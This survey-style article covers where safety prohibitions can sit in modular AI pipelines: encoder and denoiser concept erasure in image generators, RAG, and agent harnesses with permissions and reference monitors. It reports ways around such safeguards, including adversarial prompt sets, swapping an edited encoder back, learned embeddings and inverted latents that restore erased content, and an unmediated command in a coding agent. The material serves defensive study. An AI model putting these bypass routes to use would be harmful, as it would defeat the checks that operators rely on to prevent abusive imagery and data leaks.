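# Safety properties attached to one component of a modular AI pipeline

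## The parts of an AI pipeline and where a prohibition can sit

Many AI products consist of separately built parts that work in sequence. An image generator joins a program that reads text to one that draws. A chatbot that answers from a company's files joins a search engine to a language model. An agent, meaning a language model that plans and acts on its own, needs software to carry out its actions. Engineers call such a chain a pipeline and each replaceable part a component.

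Developers often want a whole pipeline to obey a prohibition, a rule that it should never produce a certain output or take a certain action, such as generating nude pictures or making a payment without approval. But they frequently build the rule into just one component, so the pipeline can still produce the forbidden result by another path through its components.

### Three pipelines in order of processing

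A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to training pictures in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by a text prompt. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a software library for such models, lists the parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that guide the image. A denoiser then predicts how much noise to remove at each step, while a scheduler determines how the steps are carried out. The denoiser works on a latent, a compressed representation of the picture, because full-size pixels would take far more computation to process. A decoder turns the finished latent back into an image. Some pipelines end with an image checker, a classifier that examines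 the finished picture. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists it as a separate, removable component of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, condense the process into one formula, which in simplified notation reads

image = D(Φ(z, E(y))).

Here y is the prompt, E the text encoder, z the starting noise, Φ the denoiser run through all its steps, and D the decoder. A developer can alter E so that forbidden words lead to harmless embeddings. The developer can also alter Φ, aiming to make the denoiser unable to produce the forbidden content from any embedding, or leave both alone and inspect the output of D. An edit to E affects only one of the formula's two inputs, y, and not z. This matters for products that accept a picture as well as text.

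Most of these parts can come from different makers. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose developers trained only the denoiser. The text encoder is an existing language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the component that converts between pixels and latents comes from another image generator, FLUX.2. The developers froze both, leaving their weights unchanged. Another language model, GPT-6, rewrites the user's short request into a detailed specification before the encoder receives it, so a filter on the user's words would examine a different text from the one that guides the drawing. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using a frozen, existing model as the encoder.

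Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way to let a language model answer from documents it did not learn in training. A retriever takes the user's query, searches a collection and returns the passages that match best. Software then combines the passages and the query into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy and Chalapathi, 2026) divides the system into retrieval, context construction and generation, and finds privacy and security risks at every stage. Developers could apply a rule against disclosing certain information through the choice of documents, the retriever's access rights, the model's training or a filter on the answer. The model can draw on both its weights and the retrieved passages, so a rule about one does not change what the other contains.

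Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* names four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness, which other authors call a scaffold, is the software and instructions around the model. Anthropic's example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model reads a receipt and decides what to do. The harness might include an instruction never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. The tools are the email and expense programs, and the environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

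The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "submit this expense", which the scaffold executes. The tool may have a wrapper, which is code that checks or limits the calls. The account under which the tool runs also has permissions, which limit what a call can do even if the wrapper allows it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) formally describes a cycle in which the agent reads its context, requests a computation, receives the output, appends it to the context and starts again. Every tool result therefore becomes a new input to the model.

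A prohibition can sit at any of these points, but it works differently at each. An instruction in the scaffold is input text that the model usually follows, whereas a missing permission stops the action regardless of the model's input.

### Properties of a component and properties of a system

"This encoder maps prompts for nude pictures to harmless embeddings" is a claim about a component, while "This website does not produce nude pictures" is a claim about a system and depends on every part of the website that influences the pictures. *AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal and weaknesses in the scaffold, permissions and oversight through which it acts. Whether something counts as a component or a system depends on the point of view, since a complete agent can be a component of something larger.

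Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers routinely fail to distinguish a component's properties from the safety of the deployed system. A model's score on a safety benchmark, or its robustness to altered inputs, is a testable property of the component. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to show that the system is safe. They draw on the study of industrial accidents, where investigators have found disasters in which every part worked as specified but the interactions between parts caused harm.

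A claim about a component and the corresponding claim about the system can come apart in four ways.

A check can be bypassed through an input path it doesn't cover, because its developers have certain inputs or actions in mind and the system accepts others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it mistakenly exempted one that could also send data out, so that command never reached the approval step.

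Someone can also replace or remove the component. Kim and Qi note that a developer who has edited CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, can reuse the edited version in other generators that still depend on CLIP. MOSS-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 use other encoders, so a safe CLIP would not make them safer. When a company publishes all the parts, as with open image generators, the person running the pipeline decides which parts to keep.

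A component can also stay the same while its setting changes. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The system had key differences in the airliner, which nobody communicated to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A similar problem arises with safety documents for AI models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a firm, RobotCorp, that wanted to build on a safety case from Google, a documented argument that a model is safe. The document was of limited use to RobotCorp because its main claim concerned deployment inside Google. The paper recommends that developers ship each model with its "safety application conditions", which are the assumptions of use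 under which the claim holds and the duties of whoever builds the model into a product.

The last is a joint effect of components that are each safe alone. Franco and Gershenson trace this result to McCullough, who showed that connecting two systems, both judged secure, can produce an insecure whole. They also report an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves the result for combined capabilities. Even earlier, in 1972, Anderson warned the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the apparently "safe" interaction between linked computers hid the dangers of linking them.

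### Two paths and one check

Suppose a company runs an assistant that must not reveal salaries. The assistant can look up employees in the personnel database through a tool wrapper that blocks questions about pay. It can also read the shared drive, which contains a spreadsheet exported from the same database, salaries included. An employee could learn a salary through either route, but the wrapper checks only the database lookups.

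Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that 1,000 requests a month would bring out a salary if nothing stopped them, 900 through the database and 100 through the spreadsheet. A wrapper that catches 90% of the database requests lets 90 through, and with the 100 from the spreadsheet the total is 190. If the developers improve the wrapper to 99%, the total falls to 109. With a perfect wrapper it is 100, and there it stays. In general, if *a* requests take the checked path, *b* take the unchecked path and the check catches a share *r* of those it meets, the number of leaks is

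*a*(1 − *r*) + *b*,

and no value of *r* brings this below *b*.

The values of *a* and *b* also don't stay fixed. An employee whose database request is refused may ask about the file next, and an agent that meets an error in one tool will often try another. If all 1,000 requests move to the spreadsheet, all 1,000 succeed, and the wrapper's accuracy no longer affects the result. A test of the wrapper would still correctly measure its accuracy as 99%.

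Suppose a check where the routes meet reads every answer before it reaches the screen, but catches only 90% of salaries from either source. It lets 100 through, as many as the perfect wrapper did, but that number does not rise when requests move from one route to the other. The company could also close the second path without any checking by deleting the spreadsheet or removing the assistant's access to the drive.

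### Complete mediation, least privilege and the reference monitor

These remedies are among the eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They meant this to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

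In the salary example, complete mediation calls for a check on the spreadsheet too, while least privilege raises the question of why the assistant could open the shared drive at all. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They added that designers who concentrate on protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, may trust the whole system more than it deserves, a warning that applies to the perfect wrapper.

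The device that puts complete mediation into practice is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972), in the first volume of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described for the Air Force. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- The system must always invoke it.
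- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two.

Anderson's worked example is a Honeywell computer of the time with the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, Anderson argued, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

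Several recent papers apply these ideas to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an unknown program, with an external monitor that permits or rejects its requests. The paper classes six of the eleven real attacks it tabulates as breaches of least privilege and three as failures of complete mediation. *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that a rule in the model's own prompt is not tamper-proof because hostile text that reaches the model can subvert the security check and the protected action at the same time. A large language model also falls far short of Anderson's third requirement, whatever its refusal rate, because nobody can analyse billions of weights completely.

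Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), and the reason is partly technical. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. But the same language model may book a flight and later edit a database, so somebody has to work out the right permissions from a request in ordinary English.

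Monitors are also limited in what they can decide. Franco and Gershenson prove that no procedure can inspect every program an agent asks to run and reject exactly those that behave like a given dangerous one. A monitor can reliably check access rights, such as whether an account may write to a file, but checking whether a picture contains nudity requires a classifier with an error rate. An image generator can therefore have complete mediation, in the sense that every picture passes through the check, but the check cannot judge every picture correctly.

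### Why developers still put rules in one component

The most obvious reason to change only one component is to save time and money. Kim and Qi describe fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as expensive and slow. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, call changes at the text encoder lightweight compared with retraining the full model. Kim and Qi note, however, that fine-tuning an encoder for safety still takes a large, carefully curated set of examples.

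A rule built into a shared component also goes into every pipeline that uses the component. Hugging Face counts over 10,000 pipelines on its site that work with its library, typically assembled from components such as a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. A developer who makes one popular encoder safe can hope to improve many products at once, including those whose makers would never have done the work themselves. Often the developer has no other option, because a company that supplies only the model does not control the scaffold or permissions that its customers add.

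Developers also want a prohibition to leave ordinary performance intact. Fine-tuning can degrade abilities unrelated to the prohibition, and a smaller edit reduces that risk. Xie and colleagues explain that erasure methods assume a model represents different concepts at least partly in separate places, so that a developer can suppress one without damaging the rest. Checks on actions can disrupt ordinary use too. Anthropic found that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval frustrate users, who sometimes tune them out. Its programming agent can now show the user a whole plan for approval at the start, which reduces interruptions but means the user doesn't decide on each step separately.

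## Image generators made safe through the text encoder

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. Many methods retrain the denoiser, while others alter only the text encoder. Most of the work on encoders deals with nudity, and it is usually tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which processes prompts with a single CLIP encoder.

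### Reasons to edit the encoder

The denoiser uses the same weights to generate every image, safe or unsafe. In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) argue that this makes it hard to change its output for unsafe prompts without also changing its output for safe ones. The two kinds of prompt are easier to separate in the text encoder. If the encoder's vectors for "a nude woman" change but its vectors for "sheep crossing a road" don't, an unmodified denoiser starting from the same noise will draw the same sheep as before.

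An encoder also has fewer weights to train, but training can still be slow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The method repeatedly searches for a reworded prompt that makes the model produce nudity again, then updates the encoder against that prompt. It uses 243 harmless prompts to preserve the model's ability to generate ordinary pictures. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TEA* that AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours to train, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD, which trains the denoiser to steer away from the concept, and about five seconds for their own encoder method.

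Zhang and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the denoiser and to the encoder, and tested both versions with adversarial prompts, which a program has reworded to get past a safeguard. Nudity still appeared for 64.79% of these prompts with the edited denoiser and 21.13% with the edited encoder, at about the same picture quality. When they applied ESD's training objective to the encoder instead, only 3.52% of the prompts succeeded, but the quality of ordinary pictures dropped sharply. Their FID, a statistical distance from real pictures for which lower is better, rose from 16.70 to 59.10, compared with 19.34 for AdvUnlearn.

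### SafeText: moving some vectors and holding others

Hu and colleagues write τ for the original encoder and τₛ for the copy they train. They define two averages:

L_e = average distance between τₛ(P) and τ(P) over unsafe prompts P

L_u = average distance between τₛ(P) and τ(P) over safe prompts P

Training then minimises L_u − λL_e, with λ set to 0.2. This loss falls as unsafe prompts move further and rises as safe prompts move. A larger λ removes more nudity but also disturbs more of the ordinary pictures.

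The two averages use different measures of distance because of a test the team ran. They changed the vectors of unsafe prompts by a fixed amount, once by rotating them, which changes only their direction, and once by stretching them, which changes only their length. Rotation removed 99.3% of the nude body parts that a detector had found in the pictures, and stretching removed 35.7%. For unsafe prompts they therefore measure only the angle, and training pushes the new vector towards a right angle with the old one. For safe prompts they use Euclidean distance, which depends on both direction and length.

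The formula doesn't specify where in the vector space an unsafe prompt should be moved, so the method relies on the denoiser generating a harmless image from most other points in that space.

For training, the team took 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a collection of nearly eight million that users had uploaded to Civitai, a site for sharing prompts. The collection already had ratings of how unsafe each prompt was, and a separate classifier checked the selection. They then measured a removal rate, the average proportional reduction in exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet finds. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the three adversarial sets at the bottom:

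| Test prompts | ESD | AdvUnlearn | SafeText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai-Unsafe | 79.6% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| NSFW | 82.6% | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| I2P | 86.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| U-Prompt | 83.9% | 88.8% | 99.4% |
| SneakyPrompt | 79.2% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 68.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85.1% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The removal rate counts exposed body parts rather than pictures, so a prompt scores 75% if the detector finds four exposed parts before the edit and one after it, even though the picture is still unsafe. The three adversarial sets also differ in difficulty. Only SneakyPrompt adapts its wording to the model under test, and SafeText's lowest score is on that set.

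SafeText changed pictures from safe prompts much less than ESD and AdvUnlearn did. The team generated each picture from the same noise before and after the edit, then compared the two with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical pictures. On three sets of safe prompts, SafeText scored between 0.206 and 0.218, ESD slightly above 0.5, and AdvUnlearn between 0.512 and 0.669. When the team applied SafeText to five other generators, the removal rate stayed above 90% on every test set.

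### Errors that the usual quality scores miss

A picture can look good and broadly fit its prompt while showing two dogs where the user asked for three. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that FID and similar scores miss this kind of damage. They used the TIFA benchmark, which has more than 25,000 questions about objects, colours, numbers and so on, based on about 4,000 prompts. Another model answers the questions by looking at the generated pictures.

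Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3 on TIFA before any edit and 63.1 with AdvUnlearn. Its score on counting fell from 63.6 to 44.5. With DES, which also alters the encoder, the generator had a better FID than the unedited version but a lower TIFA score of 71.6, and its score on prompts about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the errors to the arrangement of the vectors. Safety training squeezes the vectors of harmless prompts together, to 80% of their original spread with DES and 72% with AdvUnlearn, and changes which prompts lie close to one another. The usual training objective compares each safe prompt's new vector only with its old one, so it can miss many small shifts that together blur the difference between "two" and "three". SafeText's L_u has the same form, but Yousaf and colleagues did not include SafeText in their comparison.

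Their repair, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES. One applies when the overall spread of the vectors falls below the original, and the other when similarities between neighbouring prompts change. With SAGE, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and unsafe prompts succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 1.0% for DES and 67.6% for the unedited generator. The recovery in TIFA score is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations are, because the team changed the arrangement of the vectors and the errors mostly went away.

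### HiRM: changing the first block, aiming at the last

CLIP's encoder is a stack of blocks, each of which processes the vectors from the one before. Earlier researchers had traced visual attributes such as style to the first block, by checking which internal values decide whether the attribute appears in the picture. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tried to use this finding to remove nudity. An existing method that edits the first block directly cut the share of nude pictures on one test from 24.81% to 7.09%. Pushing the block's output for nudity terms towards random vectors cut the share to 0.75%, but ordinary pictures then barely matched their prompts. The first block seems to hold basic features that many prompts share, and the full meaning of a prompt forms only in later blocks.

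Their method, HiRM, separates the place where weights change from the place where training sets its target. Only the weights of the first block may change. The target applies to the output of the last block, and the loss is

(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c·rₜ‖²

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt, and hₜ is the last block's output for token t. The vector rₜ has length one and a random direction, and c, set to 500, scales it. Reducing the loss during training moves the vectors for a prompt about nudity close to meaningless points. The error signal passes back through the frozen blocks to the first block, which has to change so that the later blocks produce the wanted output.

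A variant replaces the random vectors with those of a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so the team instead estimates a nudity vector from pairs of prompts with and without nudity, and subtracts it.

HiRM needs very little data. For nudity, Lee and colleagues trained on a single prompt that lists related terms, with no safe prompts, and relied on the frozen blocks to preserve everything else. Training used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of what ESD needed.

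On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the random version reduced the success rate of Ring-16, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, from 95.79% to 0%. The number of successful prompts apparently fell from 91 to none, since the percentages published for this set all correspond to whole numbers out of 95. The success rate of prompts optimised for each edited model fell from 78.17% to 22.54%, which is close to AdvUnlearn's result in a similar test.

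### The same encoder inside Flux

Flux.1-dev, a newer open generator, reads each prompt through two encoders. A CLIP encoder supplies one vector summarising the whole prompt, and T5, a language model, supplies a vector for every token. In the formula from the first section, the denoiser receives E₁(y) and E₂(y) instead of E(y). Lee and colleagues put their altered CLIP into Flux without further training and left T5 unchanged.

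The altered encoder stopped 57% of the Ring-16 prompts that had succeeded in Flux, reducing their number from 84 to 36 and the success rate from 88.42% to 37.89%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it stopped every prompt that had succeeded.

The unedited T5 is a plausible explanation, because it still passes the denoiser a full description of the forbidden picture. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, altering only T5's output in Flux.1-dev. On I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts collected from real users, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 28.6% to 12.4%. A version that harmed picture quality more lowered it to 3.5%. Evidently a good deal of the unsafe content reaches the denoiser through T5, though this test used ordinary prompts and counted violence as well as nudity.

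But the denoiser also differs, and there are signs that this matters. Zhang and colleagues moved their AdvUnlearn encoder into other generators where it was the only encoder, so a second encoder cannot explain the attacks that still succeeded. Adversarial success fell from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model they had trained on. It fell from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, and only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper.

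Farashah and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Their method trains an encoder against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the vectors of unsafe prompts from those of matching safe ones, until the second network mostly fails. They altered all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including T5, and then moved the altered CLIP and T5 into Flux. After the edit, prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the same family as Ring-16, succeeded 6.33% of the time in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Flux they succeeded 48.10% of the time, down from 72.15%, even though both of its original encoders had been replaced.

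That 48.10% includes some false alarms, since the team found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs among the flagged pictures. With a second detector, which checks the whole picture against a safety policy, the rate was 16.46%, down from 46.84% before the edit. Lee and colleagues also used NudeNet, with a lower detection threshold, so their 37.89% may include false alarms as well. To isolate the effect of T5, somebody would have to run Flux with only CLIP altered and then with both encoders altered, using the same method, prompts and detector.

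### Adding an edit to the denoiser

Lee and colleagues also combined HiRM with methods that edit Flux's denoiser. Besides ESD, they used EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux, and CA, which redirects a concept to a more general one. The table gives success rates on Ring-16. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that HiRM lets through 43% of successful prompts whether or not the denoiser is also edited.

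| Denoiser edit | Alone | With HiRM | Expected with HiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 17.6% |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 12.6% |
| CA | 11.58% | 3.16% | 5.0% |

All three combinations did better than the calculation predicts. With EraseAnything, 3 prompts succeeded instead of the expected 12. The two kinds of edit may fail on different prompts, or the edited denoiser may work especially well with the scrambled vectors it now receives. With 95 prompts, the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

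Pictures matched ordinary prompts about as well as before. On another adversarial set, however, adding HiRM to CA raised the attack success rate from 3.20% to 4.40%. A clearer drawback appeared when the team combined a nudity edit in the encoder with a denoiser edit that removed 50 celebrities. Both removals still worked, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of other celebrities fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

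### Encoders that are full language models

Poppi and colleagues tested a method that also works in generators that use a general language model as their encoder, as MOSS-Image does. They ran 1,000 pairs of prompts through an ordinary language model such as Llama 3.1. The prompts in each pair describe nearly the same scene, but one is safe and the other unsafe. The average difference between the model's representations of the two prompts gives a direction from unsafe to safe.

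A direction in one model's vector space means nothing in another's, so the team fitted a translation between the two spaces from 27,000 harmless texts. It then added the translated direction v to every vector h that the generator's encoder produces:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The encoder's weights don't change, and the team didn't need to run unsafe prompts through the target generator to find the direction.

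In Qwen-Image, which uses Qwen2.5-VL as its encoder, the milder translation reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P from 38.4% to 17.1% with little loss of quality. The more aggressive translation reduced it to 8.7% but raised the FID from 31.5 to 43.1. In Z-Image-Turbo, whose encoder is Qwen3, the milder translation reduced the share from 30.4% to 10.5%. The more aggressive one reduced it to 0.2% but raised the FID from 31.7 to 73.5.

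In a control experiment, adding a random direction cut the unsafe share to 22.2% in Qwen-Image and 17.1% in Z-Image-Turbo, so some of the apparent safety comes simply from disturbing the vectors. The translated direction still did better in both generators, and with the milder translation it harmed quality less than the random direction did.

Editing the denoiser as a backup to the encoder is also harder in this generation of models. Z-Image processes text and image as one sequence with shared weights. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that earlier erasure methods typically make image generation collapse when applied directly to such a model. The paper proposes a framework that separates the text and image updates so that those methods can be used.

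### Swapping the encoder back

Zhang and colleagues present their encoder as a plug-and-play component. An operator installs the safeguard by replacing one file, and anyone with access to the pipeline can remove it by restoring the original. The denoiser is unchanged, so it can still generate nudity from the original encoder's vectors. The method of Poppi and colleagues is as easy to undo, since setting α to zero restores the original generator.

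Such a safeguard suits a website that runs the generator on its own servers, where users can send prompts but not access the files. Lee and colleagues intend theirs for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments". The safeguard offers little protection when a company publishes the whole generator for others to run. Farashah and colleagues did not test their method against people who modify the weights, and leave open whether a little retraining would bring the concept back.

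A platform can let users choose among denoisers and still supply the encoder. Lee and colleagues tried their encoder with a denoiser that someone else had tuned for more attractive pictures, and it still suppressed the erased concept in the examples they show. But AdvUnlearn's 61.27% in DreamShaper means an operator would have to test every combination on offer. The safeguard can also disappear without an attack. Upgrading from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Flux makes the platform's altered CLIP one of two encoders, and upgrading to Qwen-Image removes it.

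Farashah and colleagues prove a bound that shows what an encoder edit depends on:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + gap

The risk is the probability that a prompt leads to a forbidden picture. The risk for unsafe prompts is at most the risk for safe prompts plus the gap, which is the largest difference between the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that any classifier of a suitable kind would flag based on their vectors. For example, if safe prompts lead to nudity 0.5% of the time and the best classifier flags 60% of unsafe prompts and 57% of safe ones, the risk for unsafe prompts is at most 3.5%. This bound applies to the average over a given population of prompts, so an unusual adversarial prompt can be much more likely than average to produce a forbidden picture. The proof also assumes that the denoiser receives information about the request only through the altered encoder.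 This is false if somebody restores the old encoder file, leaves a second encoder unedited or lets users supply a picture along with the prompt.

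## Concepts erased from the denoiser and tested through three kinds of input

Every image passes through the denoiser, so a prohibition there could cover pictures that users supply, which an edit to the text encoder does not. But developers have mostly designed and tested their denoiser edits with text prompts, and the edited denoisers often produce the erased object again when given other kinds of input.

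### Three edits to the denoiser

The denoiser can predict the noise in an image with a prompt or without one, and the difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use this difference to push the picture the other way. Their method, ESD, keeps the original denoiser frozen and trains a copy so that, when the prompt names the concept c, the copy predicts

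ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy image, ε(x, c) is the original denoiser's prediction with the prompt, ε(x) is its prediction without one, and η sets the strength. With η at zero, the copy treats the word "airplane" like an empty prompt. A positive η steers it away from airplanes. Training needs only the name of the concept, because the model generates its own training images.

The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser. It suits erasing an artist's style, which should disappear only when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

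Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the share for the other nine objects also fell, to 63.2%. After churches were erased, the classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of pictures, and sometimes the edit removed only their crosses. Raising the erasure strength, η, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. The team nevertheless considered the edited weights safe to publish, and claimed that users with access to them could not get around the erasure.

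UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces training with a single calculation. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices convert the text vectors into keys, which determine where in the picture a word acts, and values, which determine what it adds there. For each original matrix W₀, UCE finds a new matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

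plus a term that keeps W close to W₀ in general. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the first sum covers the concepts to erase, each with a substitute c*, and the second covers the concepts to preserve. "Airplane" might receive the keys and values of an empty text, for example, while "bird" keeps its own. ESD and UCE both still serve as comparison methods in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also uses UCE, partly because it works in different kinds of generator.

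A denoiser that no longer responds to "car" may still draw a jeep. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small module after each cross-attention layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. The modules contain 0.37% as many weights as the denoiser. They learn the same target as ESD, with a penalty for changing parts of the picture where the concept doesn't appear. Training alternates between improving the modules and searching for prompt vectors that bring the concept back, so the modules also learn to block those vectors.

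Huang and colleagues tested all three methods with paraphrases, such as a description of a stealth bomber in place of "airplane". The erased object appeared in 17.6% of pictures with Receler, 39.9% with ESD and 42.4% with UCE. But Receler is the easiest to undo, since anyone with the files can remove the modules and recover the original generator.

### Ten objects, three kinds of input

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used each method to erase ten harmless objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They generated 150 pictures per object for most tests, and used an object detector to measure how often the erased object reappeared.

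Besides text, the tests used two kinds of input that have ordinary uses. A learned embedding is a vector that a program fits to example pictures and uses in place of a word, for instance to generate pictures of someone's own dog. An inverted latent is starting noise calculated from an existing picture so that the generator will reproduce it. Image editors use it to change one part of a photograph while keeping the rest.

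In the table, "with access" means the team prepared the input on the erased model. "Without access" means they prepared it on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then gave it to the erased model.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, without access | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
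| Learned embedding, without access, harder variant | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned embedding, with access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent and object's name, without access | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Inverted latent and object's name, with access | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, without access | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, with access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

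With no erasure, text prompts produced the object in 96.1% of pictures. Receler's adversarial training evidently helped against adversarial text and embeddings prepared without access, but much less against the other inputs. Its averages also combine very different results for different objects. Text brought back dogs in 2% of Receler's pictures, while embeddings prepared with access brought them back in 92%. For birds, the figures were 2.7% and 18%.

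With inverted latents, an empty prompt produced the object more often than a prompt naming it. This makes sense because all three methods change the denoiser's response to text about the object, and an empty prompt contains no such text. UCE's rate is almost the same with and without access, as it would be if the edited denoiser behaved like the original whenever the prompt is empty. ESD's rate drops to 57.3% without access, which suggests that ESD changes the denoiser's behaviour even when the prompt is empty.

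### Copying a picture or drawing one

Weng and colleagues conclude that the three methods disrupt the link between words and images without fully removing the concept. The results for inverted latents are weak evidence for this, because the latent already encodes the picture. When the same denoiser turns a picture into a latent and back, the second calculation roughly reverses the first, so the result should resemble the original even if the denoiser retains very little information about airplanes.

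The scores are close to what pure copying would produce. The detector found the right object in 96.1% of the source pictures, which came from the unedited generator, so copying them perfectly would also score 96.1%. UCE scored 94.9% with access and an empty prompt, and its rate for each of the ten objects was within six percentage points of the rate in the source pictures.

To separate copying from retained knowledge, researchers could train a generator on a collection with no airplanes, then test it with inverted latents of airplane pictures. If airplanes came out about 95% of the time, the test would be measuring copying. If few came out, the erased models must have kept something that this generator never learned. An easier check would be to see whether inversion reproduces pictures of an object that the unedited generator can't draw from text.

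*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial control. It distinguishes methods that destroy a model's ability to draw a concept from methods that only steer the model away from it, and tests both kinds on ten objects and three art styles. One destructive method, gradient ascent, trains the denoiser to draw the concept worse. Another, the task vector method, trains a copy of the denoiser to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

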